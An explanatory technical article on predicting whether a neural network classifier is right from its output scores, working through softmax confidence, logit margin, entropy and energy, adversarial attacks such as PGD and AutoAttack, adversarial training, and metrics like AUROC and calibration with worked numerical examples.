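# Predicting whether a neural network is right from its outputs alone, on ordinary and adversarial inputs

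## The question, and the background it needs

A neural network classifier sorts inputs into a fixed set of classes, such as photographs into cats and ships, or customer messages into departments. Engineers train it by adjusting its internal parameters on examples that people have already labelled. Given a new input, the trained network produces a score for every class, and its answer is the class with the highest score. It gives an answer whether or not that answer is right, so anyone who acts on it needs some way to tell right answers from wrong ones. Users have the scores but not the true label, since they wouldn't need the classifier if they had it. The question is how well the scores alone can predict whether the answer is right, both on ordinary inputs and on inputs that someone has altered to cause a mistake.

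For ordinary inputs, the problem is called failure prediction or misclassification detection. *Rethinking Confidence Calibration for Failure Prediction* (2023) describes it as separating incorrect from correct predictions by how their confidence ranks. Such a ranking is usually wanted for *rejection*, which means withholding the answer when the score falls below a threshold. Rejection can work well on *benign* inputs, those no attacker has altered. *What Can We Learn From The Selective Prediction And Uncertainty Estimation Performance* (Galil, Dabbah and El-Yaniv, 2023) gives the example of a small network tested on CIFAR-10, a standard collection of tiny colour photographs in ten classes. The network is right on about 95% of all the test images, and on about 99.5% of the 80% where it is most confident. Altered inputs are harder because the attacker searches for inputs on which the network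 fails.

### From an input to an answer

An image reaches the classifier as a list of numbers, three colour values for each pixel. The network passes them through many layers of arithmetic, and the last layer gives one number per class. These raw class scores are the *logits*. They can be negative and they have no natural scale, so a function called *softmax* turns them into positive numbers that sum to one. For class i with logit z_i, the softmax probability is

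p_i = exp(z_i) / (exp(z_1) + exp(z_2) + … + exp(z_K)),

where K is the number of classes.

Suppose a network classifies images as cat, dog or ship, and a photograph of a cat produces the logits 3, 2 and −1. The exponentials are 20.09, 7.39 and 0.37, which add up to 27.84. Dividing each by the sum gives probabilities of 0.72, 0.27 and 0.01, so the network's answer is cat. The *confidence*, meaning the largest softmax probability, is 0.72, and the *logit margin*, meaning the largest logit minus the second largest, is 1.

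Adding 5 to every logit changes none of the probabilities, but doubling every logit does. Doubling logits of 3, 2 and −1 raises the confidence from 0.72 to 0.88 and leaves the answer and the order of the classes the same. A network whose logits are all twice as large as another's gives the same answer to every input, but with higher confidence. So a confidence of 0.88 does not by itself mean that the answer is right 88% of the time.

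A *correctness predictor* is any rule or model that scores how likely a network's answer is to be right, without using the true label. Confidence is the simplest example, and the logit margin is another.

### Adversarial inputs and the search for them

An *adversarial input* is one that somebody has altered, within a set limit, to cause a wrong answer. The term covers both failed and successful attempts, though some works define it more narrowly. For example, *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks* (Croce and Hein, 2020) uses it only for changes that alter the network's decision.

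The limit is the *perturbation budget*, written ε. For images, the most common budget applies to each colour value separately (an ℓ∞ limit). Colour values run from 0 to 255, and ε = 8/255 lets the attacker change each one by at most 8, so a value of 120 may end anywhere between 112 and 128. A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 values, and the attacker may change every one by the full 8. The result usually looks like the original with faint noise.

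Random noise of this size usually has little effect, so attackers search for noise that causes errors, most often with *projected gradient descent*, or PGD. The search usually tries to increase the cross-entropy loss, which is the negative logarithm of the probability that the network gives to the true class. For the cat photograph, the loss is −log 0.72, or 0.33, and it grows as the probability of cat falls. An attacker with full access to the network proceeds as follows.

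1. Start from the original image, or from a random point within the budget around it.
2. Compute the gradient of the loss, which shows for every colour value whether raising it or lowering it would increase the loss.
3. Move every colour value a small fixed step, for example 2/255, in the direction that increases the loss.
4. Pull any value that has strayed more than ε from its original back to the limit.
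5. Return to step 2, for ten rounds in a quick attack (PGD-10) and a hundred or more in a thorough one.

Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, write one round as

x_{t+1} = Π( x_t + α · sign(∇L(x_t, y)) ),

where L is the loss, y the true class, α the step size and Π the pulling back in step 4. If the search takes the logits of the cat photograph from 3, 2 and −1 to 2.4, 2.6 and −1, the network's answer becomes dog, with a confidence of 0.54, while a person still sees a cat.

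PGD can also fail for reasons unrelated to the network's robustness. Croce and Hein attribute much of this problem to PGD's fixed step size and its loss function. When the network gives the true class a probability very close to 1, the gradient of the cross-entropy loss is so small that the computer rounds it to zero, and the attack has no direction to follow. They showed this on a published CIFAR-10 network, where the gradient was zero for almost every colour value and PGD failed. Dividing all the logits by a constant, which doesn't change the network's answers, made the attack work, so the network had looked robust only because its logits were large.

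Their remedy was *AutoAttack*, a fixed sequence of four attacks with nothing for the user to tune. Two are versions of PGD that choose their own step size. One of these uses the cross-entropy loss. The other uses a loss built from logit differences,

−(z_y − largest other logit) / (largest logit − third largest logit),

which for the cat photograph is −(3 − 2)/(3 + 1) = −0.25, and stays at −0.25 when the logits double. The third attack looks for the smallest change that flips the answer, and the fourth, Square Attack, uses no gradients and only queries the network. Each attack runs on the images that survived the ones before it. When Croce and Hein ran the sequence on more than 50 classifiers from 35 papers, it gave a lower accuracy than the original paper had reported in all but two cases, and for 13 networks the drop exceeded ten percentage points.

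The *robust accuracy* of a network is the share of test inputs that it still classifies correctly under the strongest attack tried within the budget. Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues (2021) point out in *RobustBench* that computing it exactly is intractable in general. Attacks give only an upper bound, because an input that survives every attack tried may still be misclassified under another. In one of their cases, AutoAttack left a network with 18.50% robust accuracy, and running Square Attack from 30 starting points instead of one cut that to 7.40%.

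### Training against attack, and how far it has come

An ordinary network has almost no resistance to adversarial attacks. RobustBench, a public leaderboard based on work by Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues, includes one for comparison. That network correctly classifies 94.78% of benign CIFAR-10 test images, but 0.0% under AutoAttack at 8/255.

The main defence is *adversarial training*, in which the network trains on attacked inputs. Mądry and colleagues define the goal as finding the network constants that minimise the loss when an attacker changes each training image to raise the loss as far as the budget allows. In practice, the programmer runs PGD on each batch of images and then updates the network on the results. With ten attack steps per update, training takes many times more computation. In 2017, their best CIFAR-10 network trained this way reached 46% accuracy against their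 own strongest attacks. The leaderboard now lists it at 44.04%, measured with AutoAttack.

As of April 2026, the top entry on the leaderboard has 73.71% robust accuracy and 93.68% accuracy on benign images. Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024) trained it partly on 300 million synthetic images in *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*, and *Sensitivity as a Double-Edged Sword* (June 2026) still ranks it first. The second entry has a higher AutoAttack score, 75.28%, but an attack tailored to that network's unusual design lowered its robust accuracy to 73.10%. In *Vision Transformers Beat WideResNets on Small Scale Datasets Adversarial Robustness*, Wu, Song and colleagues (2025) report 74.97% under AutoAttack and 95.76% on benign images for a different type of network, which is not on the leaderboard.

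These are the best cases. *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) took 98 *robustly trained networks* (products of adversarial training or a related method) from the same CIFAR-10 leaderboard, and their robust accuracy averages 53.44%. Robust training also lowers accuracy on benign images, where these networks average about 7.6 points below ordinary networks of matching or similar design. More computing power will not close the gap soon. Bartoldson and colleagues fitted curves to their training runs, and the curves flatten out near 90% robust accuracy, a level that would take an amount of computation they call impractical. A network under attack will therefore go on making mistakes, and it would be useful to know which of its answers are wrong.

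### Wrong, attacked, fragile

Work on this subject deals with three properties that are easily confused: the answer may be wrong, the input may have been attacked, and the answer may be fragile, meaning that some change to the input within the attack budget would alter it. The *input margin*, the size of the smallest change to the input that changes the predicted class, measures fragility. For an ordinary network under a strong attack, the three properties nearly coincide, which is probably why the confusion has lasted. One can hold without another in the following cases.

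| Case | Wrong? | Attacked? | Fragile? |
|---|---|---|---|
| An attack that fails | No | Yes | Often |
| A benign image that the network misclassifies | Yes | No | Sometimes |
| A correct answer on a benign image that a tiny change would flip | No | No | Yes |
| An attacked image that people no longer see as its labelled class | By the label, yes; by eye, perhaps not | Yes | Either |

Attacks often fail against robustly trained networks. The top leaderboard network still classifies 7,371 of the 10,000 test images correctly under AutoAttack. But a correct answer on an attacked image may well be fragile. Suppose the smallest change that flips the answer has size 9/255. An attacker with a budget of 8/255 can't flip the answer, but can move the image to within 1/255 of a different one. A fragility test run on the attacked image would then flag the answer even though it is correct.

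The same network misclassifies 632 benign test images. Because nobody has tampered with these images, a perfect attack detector would flag none of them. Some of the wrong answers are fragile in a harmless sense, since a small change to the image would correct them. Others are stable mistakes that no change within the budget would alter.

On an ordinary network, fragility at 8/255 is useless as a sign of error on benign images. The network's robust accuracy is zero, so all of its correct answers are fragile, and a rule that rejected fragile answers would reject them all. A finer measure of how fragile each answer is might still be informative. The top robust network does better, but the rule would still discard about a fifth of its correct answers. It is right on 9,368 benign images and keeps 7,371 of those answers under attack, so 1,997 correct answers are fragile.

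The last case in the table puts the meaning of "wrong" in doubt. A benchmark keeps the original label after the attack, on the assumption that a change of 8/255 never alters what a picture shows. Bartoldson and colleagues tested this assumption on the 2,629 attacked test images that their best network misclassified. Three members of the research team labelled each image and rated their confidence as low or high, and OpenAI's GPT-4 also labelled each image. An image counted as valid if at least two of the four gave the original label, or if one person gave it with high confidence. The other 727 images were invalid. In 39% of these, most of the people saw the same wrong class as the network, and in the rest no class was clear.

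The study's main figure is that roughly 10% of attacked images no longer fit their label. This is the average human error, assuming people would correctly label all 7,371 images that the network got right. The 727 images are 7.3% of the test set. Both numbers are uncertain because there were only three raters, all from the research team, and nobody checked the 7,371 images, some of which may also have lost their subject. *A Note on Implementation Errors in Recent Adaptive Attacks Against Multi-Resolution Self-Ensembles* (2025) offers some support. It describes attacked images from CIFAR-100, a similar collection with a hundred classes, in which both the network and people saw a road where the label was house, and a mountain where it was sea. The people were a lecture audience choosing from a short list of classes, so these examples show that the problem occurs but not how often.

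This limits how well a correctness predictor can score. About 280 of the network's 2,629 errors under attack (39% of 727) are answers that most of the raters would have given too, and a predictor would have to call those answers wrong to get a perfect score. Bartoldson and colleagues propose dropping the invalid images from the benchmark, which raises their network's accuracy from 73.71% to 79.49%. Results that keep the original labels contain some of this noise, and they contain more of it when the network under attack is robust, because attacks on robust networks are more likely to change what people see.

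### What a system should reject

A classifier with rejection returns its answer when the correctness score is at least some threshold t, and "don't know" otherwise. Much of the earlier work used the score to detect attacked inputs and refuse to answer them. This is sensible for an ordinary network, because its answers on attacked inputs are usually wrong. *Two Coupled Rejection Metrics Can Tell Adversarial Examples Apart* (Pang, Zhang and colleagues, 2021) reports that an ordinary network was right on only 0.22% of CIFAR-10 images attacked with PGD-10.

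With adversarial training, the same type of network was right on 53.58% of attacked images and 82.67% of benign ones. Given 10,000 attacked images, a perfect attack detector would reject them all, including the 5,358 the network classified correctly. A perfect error detector would reject only the 4,642 it got wrong. Given 10,000 benign images, the attack detector would reject nothing and let 1,733 errors through, all of which the error detector would catch. Pang and colleagues conclude that rejection should depend on whether the network will misclassify the input, and they train a score for that purpose, called rectified confidence.

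Detecting attacks is still useful. An operator may want to block whoever is sending them, or may distrust any attacked input because the next attempt could succeed. But detecting attacks is a different task from detecting errors, and success at the first is poor evidence of success at the second. An attacker can also try to fool either kind of detector as well as the network. An *adaptive attack* is designed with knowledge of the whole system, including the correctness predictor.

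### Measuring a correctness predictor

A predictor's own accuracy, the share of answers it correctly marks as right or wrong, is a very misleading measure when one outcome is rare. For example, the ordinary network is right on 0.22% of attacked images, or 22 in 10,000. A predictor that marks every answer as wrong, without looking at the outputs, is 99.78% accurate but useless, because it never identifies a correct answer.

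Researchers therefore prefer to measure ranking. The *AUROC* (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) is the chance that a randomly chosen correct answer scores above a randomly chosen wrong one, with ties counting half. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1. Suppose a network gives three right answers, scored 0.95, 0.80 and 0.60, and two wrong ones, scored 0.70 and 0.40. Of the six pairs of one right and one wrong answer, the right answer scores higher in all but one (0.60 against 0.70), so the AUROC is 5/6, or about 0.83. The predictor that always says "wrong" gives every answer the same score, so every pair is a tie and its AUROC is 0.5.

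AUROC can mislead when an experiment pools benign and attacked inputs. Pang and colleagues' ordinary network is right on 95.36% of benign images and 0.22% of attacked ones. If we pool 10,000 of each and score every benign input 1 and every attacked input 0, the AUROC is 0.98, even though the score can't separate right answers from wrong ones within either group, where its AUROC is 0.5. A high pooled AUROC can therefore come entirely from detecting attacks, and only separate figures for the two groups would show this.

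An AUROC also doesn't measure performance at any particular threshold. *TPR-95 accuracy* is the accuracy on the answers that remain after applying a threshold that rejects at most 5% of the correct ones (a true positive rate of 95%). If there are 100 right and 100 wrong answers, and the threshold rejects 5 of the right ones and 40 of the wrong ones, 95 right and 60 wrong answers remain. Accuracy rises from 50% to 95/155, or 61%.

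TPR-95 figures for different networks should be compared with care because they depend on how accurate each network was to begin with. Using confidence as the score on benign images, Pang and colleagues report that accuracy on the accepted images rose from 95.36% to 98.40% for the ordinary network and from 82.67% to 87.39% for the adversarially trained one. The second gain is larger in points, but if the threshold rejected the full 5% of correct predictions it was allowed to, confidence caught about 600 of the adversarially trained network's 1,733 errors, roughly one third, compared with about 317 of the ordinary network's 464, roughly two thirds. On attacked images, the adversarially trained network's accuracy rose from 53.58% to 57.23%.

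The threshold also has to be set on labelled data, and it may not suit other data. Brom and Weigang (2026), in *Confidence Is Not a Promise*, studied models that choose among text options and return a probability for each. For one commercial model, they set a threshold on English inputs so that accepted decisions would be at least 95% accurate. Accepted decisions met that target in 8 of 51 other locales, with no attacker involved.

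*Calibration* is agreement between stated confidence and the frequency of being right. A calibrated network is right on 80% of the answers it gives with confidence 0.8. Brom and Weigang stress that calibration is a property of groups of predictions and implies nothing about any single answer. To compute the usual measure, expected calibration error, we sort answers into bins by confidence, find the gap between average confidence and accuracy in each bin, and average the gaps, weighting each by the number of answers in its bin. Suppose a network gives ten answers at confidence 0.9, of which eight are right, and ten at 0.6, of which six are right. The gaps are 0.1 and 0, so the calibration error is 0.05. With few answers per bin, the estimate comes out too high because chance alone produces gaps.

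A calibrated score can be bad at finding errors, as Galil and colleagues show with two models that predict stock movements. Model A is right 95% of the time and gives every prediction a confidence of 0.95. It is perfectly calibrated, but its AUROC is only 0.5 because the score never varies. Model B is right only 40% of the time, but its confidence is 0.6 whenever it is right and 0.4 whenever it is wrong. Its calibration error is 0.4, which is poor, yet its AUROC is 1. An investor using model B can avoid every loss by ignoring predictions with confidence below 0.5, but model A's confidence gives no way to avoid the 5% of predictions that are wrong.

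Calibration can also change without affecting ranking. *Failure Detection in Medical Image Classification* (2022) simulated two models with 10,000 answers each. The second model's confidence scores were the first's shifted by a constant. The calibration errors were 0.02 and 0.45, but the AUROC for spotting errors was identical.

The same paper also argues that *temperature scaling*, which divides all logits by one fitted constant, can only move the rejection threshold and never the ranking. This is guaranteed only when there are two classes. With three or more, temperature scaling can change the order of confidences. For example, an input with logits 3, 2 and −9 has confidence 0.73, and ranks below an input with logits 3, 1.2 and 1.2, which has confidence 0.75. Dividing all the logits by 2 changes the confidences to 0.62 and 0.55, which reverses the order. Temperature scaling is the standard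 repair for calibration, and *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (2017) found it the simplest method and often the most effective. Galil and colleagues found that it also consistently improved AUROC for classifiers on ImageNet, a large photograph collection with 1,000 classes.

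## Scores computed from a single output

The simplest correctness predictors need only the logits from one run of the network. Confidence and the logit margin are two of them, and three others are common. *Entropy* measures how evenly the probabilities spread over the classes:

H = −(p_1 log p_1 + … + p_K log p_K).

It is 0 when one class has all the probability, and log K when every class has the same share. The *maximum logit* is the largest class score before softmax. The *energy score* is minus the logarithm of the sum that softmax divides by:

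E = −log(exp(z_1) + … + exp(z_K)).

A wrong answer should have high entropy and high energy, so *DECIDER* (2024), a paper on failure detection, reverses the sign of both so that a higher score means the answer is more likely to be correct. The five scores for the cat photograph, with logits 3, 2 and −1, are as follows.

| Score | Value | Value after adding 5 to every logit |
|---|---|---|
| Confidence | 0.72 | 0.72 |
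| Negative entropy | −0.64 | −0.64 |
| Logit margin | 1 | 1 |
| Maximum logit | 3 | 8 |
| Negative energy | 3.33 | 8.33 |

With two classes, confidence, entropy and the logit margin rank all inputs identically, because each depends only on the gap between the two logits. With more classes they can disagree. Suppose a network with 1,000 classes gives one image a top logit 5 above the other 999, which are all equal. The margin is 5, but the confidence is only 0.13 because the other 999 small probabilities add up to 0.87. On another image, the top two logits differ by 1 and the other classes have negligible probability, so the margin is 1 and the confidence is 0.73. The first image therefore has the larger margin but the lower confidence.

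### The 2016 baseline

*A Baseline for Detecting Misclassified and Out-of-Distribution Examples in Neural Networks* (Hendrycks and Gimpel, 2016) made confidence the standard of comparison. Hendrycks and Gimpel trained networks on vision, language and speech tasks and tested whether right answers had higher confidence than wrong ones. Their classification results follow.

| Task | Error rate | AUROC of confidence | Mean confidence when wrong |
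|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits (MNIST) | 1.7% | 0.97 | 0.86 |
| CIFAR-10 | 5.0% | 0.93 | 0.80 |
| CIFAR-100 | 20.7% | 0.87 | 0.66 |
| Film reviews, positive or negative | 11.9% | 0.82 | 0.74 |
| Newsgroup posts, 15 subjects | 7.3% | 0.89 | 0.53 |
| News stories, 6 subjects | 2.5% | 0.89 | 0.77 |
| News stories, 40 subjects | 7.6% | 0.91 | 0.62 |
| Parts of speech in newspaper text | 3.7% | 0.96 | 0.71 |
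| Parts of speech in tweets | 12.6% | 0.89 | 0.69 |

The last column shows why few people had trusted these numbers. The digit network's average confidence was 0.86 on its wrong answers and 0.91 on random noise. Confidence was badly misleading as a probability, but it still ranked answers well because right answers usually had even higher confidence. Hendrycks and Gimpel also tried the distance between the softmax probabilities and a uniform distribution, which ranks inputs exactly as entropy does, and got results very similar to those for confidence.

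There is also a theoretical reason to start from confidence. If the softmax probabilities were the true probabilities of each class given the input, confidence would be the exact chance that the answer is right, and no other score could rank answers better. *How to Fix a Broken Confidence Estimator* (Cattelan and Silva, 2023) traces this result, known as Chow's rule, to 1970. Another score can therefore rank answers better only if it corrects errors in the network's probabilities.

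### Rivals on benign inputs

*A Call to Reflect on Evaluation Practices for Failure Detection* (Jaeger, Lüth and colleagues, 2022) compared confidence with entropy, the maximum logit and several methods that need extra training. The tests used six image collections, including wildlife photographs and tissue slides, and covered corrupted images, unfamiliar subtypes and unknown classes. No published method consistently beat confidence across these tests. Confidence, or its average over repeated randomised runs, was best or close to best everywhere except on unknown classes.

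In *When Does Perturbation Consistency Add Information Beyond Softmax Confidence?*, Kalita and Singh (2026) retrained the last layer of four ImageNet-trained convolutional networks for each of four image collections: CIFAR-10, the similar STL-10, outdoor scenes and retinal scans. They ran each combination three times, for a total of 48 runs on unaltered images.

In *A Canary in the Neural Mine*, Shin and Kim (2026) studied confident errors, which are dangerous because a system that rejects only low-confidence answers lets them through. They tested five ImageNet networks on 77 sets of difficult images each, for a total of 385 combinations. Seventy-five of the sets apply 15 kinds of corruption, such as blur and noise, at five strengths. The other two are ImageNet-R, which contains artistic renditions, and ImageNet-A, which contains unaltered photographs collected because classifiers get them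 wrong. Their comparison covered 19 existing scores, including confidence. In the table, the first column of figures gives AUROC for Kalita and Singh's networks, and the other columns give it for three of Shin and Kim's.

| Score | Four networks, unaltered images | ViT-B/16, difficult images | ConvNeXt-B, difficult images | EfficientNet-B4, difficult images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Confidence | 0.876 | 0.854 | 0.853 | 0.832 |
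| Logit margin | 0.874 | – | – | – |
| Negative entropy | 0.870 | – | – | – |
| Maximum logit | 0.804 | 0.802 | 0.808 | 0.785 |
| Negative energy | 0.784 | 0.774 | 0.760 | 0.675 |

Confidence, the margin and entropy perform almost equally well. Entropy was slightly better than confidence on the retinal scans (0.782 against 0.778), and the margin was slightly better than confidence on a separate group of vision transformers (0.895 against 0.891). Doctor, a score that in its simplest form ranks inputs by the sum of their squared probabilities, was within 0.004 of confidence on all three of Shin and Kim's networks in the table. The maximum logit and the energy score do clearly worse in every column. They are also the two scores that change when the same amount is added to every logit.

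### What softmax discards

Adding a constant c to every logit multiplies every exponential by exp(c), which then cancels:

exp(z_i + c) / (exp(z_1 + c) + … + exp(z_K + c)) = exp(c) exp(z_i) / (exp(c) (exp(z_1) + … + exp(z_K))) = p_i.

The logits (16, 2, 1) and (10, −4, −5) differ by 6 in every position, so they produce the same probabilities. Both give a confidence of 0.999999 and a margin of 14, but their maximum logits are 16 and 10.

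In exact arithmetic, the probabilities preserve everything else about the logits. The logarithm of p_i is z_i minus a constant shared by all classes, so taking logarithms recovers the logits up to that constant. Subtracting their average then gives 9.67, −4.33 and −5.33 for both inputs. Cattelan and Silva use this to compute logit-based scores when only the probabilities are available.

The missing constant seems to provide little information about whether an answer is right. The cross-entropy loss depends only on the probabilities, so training does not tie the constant to correctness. The constant may help to recognise unfamiliar objects, and researchers proposed the maximum logit for this purpose. Jaeger and colleagues measured the error rate among accepted answers, averaged over all thresholds. For a convolutional network on familiar wildlife photographs, the average was 6.2% with confidence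 and 9.0% with the maximum logit. For a network trained on house numbers and tested on digits mixed with CIFAR-10 pictures, the maximum logit was slightly better, at 5.2% compared with 5.5% for confidence.

The energy score has a further handicap. Because confidence is exp(largest logit) divided by the sum of the exponentials,

−E = largest logit − log(confidence).

If two inputs have the same maximum logit, negative energy gives the higher score to the input with the lower confidence. The cat photograph, with logits 3, 2 and −1, scores 3.33. A much clearer picture with logits 3, −1 and −1 has a confidence of 0.96 but scores only 3.04. This is probably part of why energy comes last in every column. Kalita and Singh attribute its weakness in their tests to the uncalibrated logit scale of the retrained layers.

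Softmax also loses information through rounding. In ordinary 32-bit arithmetic, confidence becomes exactly 1 once the margin passes about 17, so answers with margins of 20 and 30 get the same confidence. Jaeger and colleagues found rounding errors in 82% of a vision transformer's outputs on CIFAR-10. Switching to 64-bit arithmetic raised the AUROC of confidence from 0.86 to 0.95 with no change to the network. Rounding may partly explain why some published scores outperform confidence, since a score that skips softmax avoids these ties.

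### When confidence can be repaired

Networks differ widely in how well their confidence predicts whether they are right, and an average over networks does not show this. Galil and colleagues tested confidence as a score on 523 ImageNet classifiers. One vision transformer was 99% accurate on the 47% of images where it was most confident. EfficientNet-V2-XL, though highly accurate overall, could not reach 95% on its most confident share of the images, however small that share was.

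Cattelan and Silva asked whether a different formula could fix such cases without retraining. They tested 84 ImageNet classifiers, using 5,000 labelled images to tune each score and 45,000 to evaluate it. Their measure is based on the average error rate among accepted answers, rescaled so that 0 is a perfect ranking and 1 is a random one. Several formulas gave a worthwhile gain over confidence for 58 of the networks, but none did for the other 26.

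The best method subtracts the average logit from every logit, then divides the largest result by the p-norm of all the results. This norm is (|z_1|^p + … + |z_K|^p)^(1/p), where z_1, …, z_K are the centred logits and p is tuned on the labelled images. Fewer than 500 images were enough for near-optimal results. On EfficientNet-V2-XL, the method cut the ranking measure from 0.44 to 0.17. The network could then achieve a 2% error rate on 55% of the images, whereas its error rate had never fallen below 5% with plain confidence. The new score improves the ranking even though it ignores two parts of the output, the constant common to all the logits and their overall scale.

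In Cattelan and Silva's experiments, the repairable networks tended to be underconfident, with too much probability on implausible classes. The 1,000-class image with a margin of 5 and a confidence of 0.13 is an extreme case. Cattelan and Silva had expected overconfidence to be the cause. They instead suspect training methods that replace the hard label with a softened one, but they did not establish this.

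Temperature scaling can correct the same fault. A temperature T can't change the order of inputs by maximum logit or by logit margin, since it divides all of those scores by the same number. It can change their order by confidence, because

(1 − confidence) / confidence = the sum, over every other class k, of exp(−(largest logit − z_k)/T).

When T is very small, the runner-up dominates this sum, and ranking by confidence becomes ranking by margin. When T is very large, every class contributes about equally, and the ranking approaches ranking by the largest logit minus the average logit. The two 1,000-class images have confidences of 0.13 and 0.73 at T = 1, but 0.96 and 0.88 at T = 0.5, which reverses their order.

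Lowering the temperature should therefore help networks that spread probability too widely, and the evidence is consistent with this. *Which models are innately best at uncertainty estimation?* (2022), an earlier version of the study by Galil and colleagues, reports that the networks whose AUROC improved tended to be those given a temperature below 1. On EfficientNet-V2-XL, Cattelan and Silva found that the usual temperature, fitted to improve the probabilities, reduced the ranking measure from 0.44 to 0.35. A temperature chosen for ranking reduced it to 0.196, close to the 0.194 of the plain logit margin. On VGG16, an older network, the usual temperature barely changed the measure, from 0.184 to 0.185.

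Rabanser and Papernot (2025), in *What Does It Take to Build a Performant Selective Classifier?*, argue that temperature scaling rarely changes how predictions rank by confidence, so it does little to bring that ranking closer to the ideal. They recommend scores that use richer information than the final output. Kalita and Singh's results are consistent with this, since their networks had an AUROC of 0.876 both before and after scaling. The disagreement with Galil and colleagues seems to come from differences between the networks. A single temperature helps when the probabilities of unlikely classes distort confidence, and has little effect otherwise.

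### Errors that stay confident

Even a well-tuned score leaves some errors near the top of the ranking, and Shin and Kim give a geometric reason. The vision transformer they study represents an image as 768 numbers just before its last layer, which turns them into 1,000 logits. Confidence reduces those logits to a single number. To a first approximation, confidence near any given image changes along only one direction in the 768-dimensional space and stays the same along the other 767. The representations of a correctly classified image and a misclassified one can therefore differ in all of those 767 directions and still have equal confidence.

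The 1,000 logits may keep all 768 dimensions. The loss comes from reducing them to one score, whether by the margin or any other smooth formula. The argument shows only that the score *could* miss useful information. To look for such information, Shin and Kim built CANARY, which uses more than the output. It removes the main directions of variation from the 768 numbers, measures how far the remainder lies from correctly classified training images of the predicted class, and combines that distance with confidence.

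CANARY matched or beat confidence by AUROC in 379 of the 385 combinations, but the gains were small. The average AUROC rose from 0.854 to 0.855 on the vision transformer and from 0.832 to 0.841 on EfficientNet-B4, where confidence was weakest. Shin and Kim acknowledge that CANARY can't catch an image that looks typical of the wrong class. This is a real problem on ImageNet-A, a set of photographs selected for their difficulty but not altered by an attacker. There, the AUROC of confidence was 0.68 for the vision transformer and 0.55, close to guessing, for ResNet-50, a widely used convolutional network. CANARY added less than 0.003 to either score.

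### Why an ordinary attack makes confidence worse than guessing

An attacker can use PGD to make difficult images rather than find them. PGD is designed only to increase the loss, but on a network with standard training it also produces high confidence in the wrong class. The following example uses the cat photograph.

1. The logits are 3 for cat, 2 for dog and −1 for ship. The gradient of the cross-entropy loss with respect to each logit is that class's probability, minus 1 for the true class. This gives −0.28 for cat, 0.27 for dog and 0.01 for ship, so the loss rises if cat falls and dog rises.
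2. PGD moves every colour value in the direction that has this effect. Each change does very little, but there are 3,072 of them in a CIFAR-10 image. If each one shifts the gap between dog and cat by 0.003 on average, together they shift it by about 9.
3. When the two logits meet at 2.5, the answer is about to change, the confidence is 0.49 and the loss is 0.71. Nothing in the search stops it here. The loss keeps growing as the probability of cat approaches zero, so the remaining rounds push further in the same direction.
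4. The search ends with, say, 0 for cat, 8 for dog and −1 for ship. The network's answer is dog with a confidence of 0.9995, whereas its correct answer on the original photograph had a confidence of 0.72.

When many attacked images get wrong answers with very high confidence, ranking answers by confidence tends to put the wrong ones above the correct ones. Suppose three correct answers on benign images have confidences of 0.999, 0.95 and 0.72, and three wrong answers on attacked images have 0.9995, 0.998 and 0.99. The correct answer has the higher confidence in only two of the nine pairs, so the AUROC is 0.22.

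Kalita and Singh measured the effect on 14 CIFAR-10 networks not trained against attacks. On benign images, confidence separated right from wrong answers with an AUROC of 0.920. They then ran ten rounds of PGD and tested whether benign images had higher confidence than attacked ones. The AUROC was 0.370 at a budget of 2/255, 0.105 at 4/255 and 0.023 at 8/255. At the largest budget, the attacked image had the higher confidence in about 98% of pairs of one benign and one attacked image. The energy score did no better (0.366, 0.106 and 0.022) because the attack also raises the largest logit.

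These figures measure attack detection, since they compare benign images with attacked ones. Confidence also fails as an error detector among attacked images alone. On four of the networks, with 20 rounds of PGD, its AUROC was 0.10 at 4/255 and 0.06 at 8/255. The attack lowers the true class's probability even when it fails to change the answer, so the few answers that stay correct have much lower confidence than the wrong ones. At 4/255 the attack succeeded 98% of the time, so few correct answers remained to compare. Robustly trained networks behave differently, because an attack within the budget can't change their logits nearly as much.

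Reversing the score, so that we reject the most confident answers, raises the AUROC on attacked images from 0.023 to 0.977. But it lowers the AUROC on benign images from 0.920 to 0.080, because there it rejects the answers most likely to be right. Reversal would help only if we already knew which images had been attacked, and only while attackers kept pushing confidence as high as possible.

### Attacks that stop at the decision boundary

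Some attacks, including one of the four in AutoAttack, look for the smallest change to an input that alters the network's answer. The inputs they produce lie close to the *decision boundary*, the set of inputs on which the two largest logits are equal. On the boundary, the logit margin is 0 and confidence is at most 0.5, because two equal probabilities can't add up to more than 1.

The attacked cat photograph with logits 2.4, 2.6 and −1 lies close to the boundary, with a margin of 0.2 and a confidence of 0.54, so a rule that rejects confidences below 0.6 catches it. It is easier to catch than a typical natural mistake, since the wrong answers of Hendrycks and Gimpel's CIFAR-10 network had an average confidence of 0.80.

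The same score on the same network can therefore look excellent or worse than chance, depending on when the attack stops. A test that uses only smallest-change attacks makes confidence look like a good defence, even though a longer search would defeat it. An attacker who is allowed a larger change than the attack needs can also stop in between, for example when the wrong class reaches a confidence of 0.95. Many correct answers have similar confidence, so no threshold would separate them from the attack.

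## Predictors trained on the output

Confidence, the logit margin and similar scores are fixed formulas that rank answers from least to most likely to be right. A single threshold on confidence therefore cannot reject both the very confident errors produced by PGD and the unconfident errors produced by smallest-change attacks while keeping the correct answers in between. A model that learns from examples can accept a middle band of confidence, or use several logits at once.

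1. Train the classifier, then freeze it. Methods such as rectified confidence skip this step and train both parts together.
2. Run the classifier on labelled inputs that it did not train on. It is almost always right on its own training data, which would leave too few errors to learn from.
3. For each input, record the logits or probabilities, together with a 1 if the answer was right and a 0 if it was wrong.
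4. Train a second model to predict the 1 or 0 from the recorded numbers. Its output on a new input is the correctness score.

The second model can be as simple as logistic regression, which multiplies each recorded number by a learned weight, adds the products to get a sum s, and returns 1/(1 + exp(−s)). Chen, Navrátil and colleagues (2018), in *Confidence Scoring Using Whitebox Meta-models with Linear Classifier Probes*, used logistic regression and gradient boosting, which combines many small decision trees. They trained the classifier on 30,000 of the 50,000 CIFAR-10 training images and the second model on another 10,000, and kept the remaining 10,000 for tuning. Setting data aside lowered the classifier's accuracy to 90.4%, compared with 92.5% for the same design trained on the full set.

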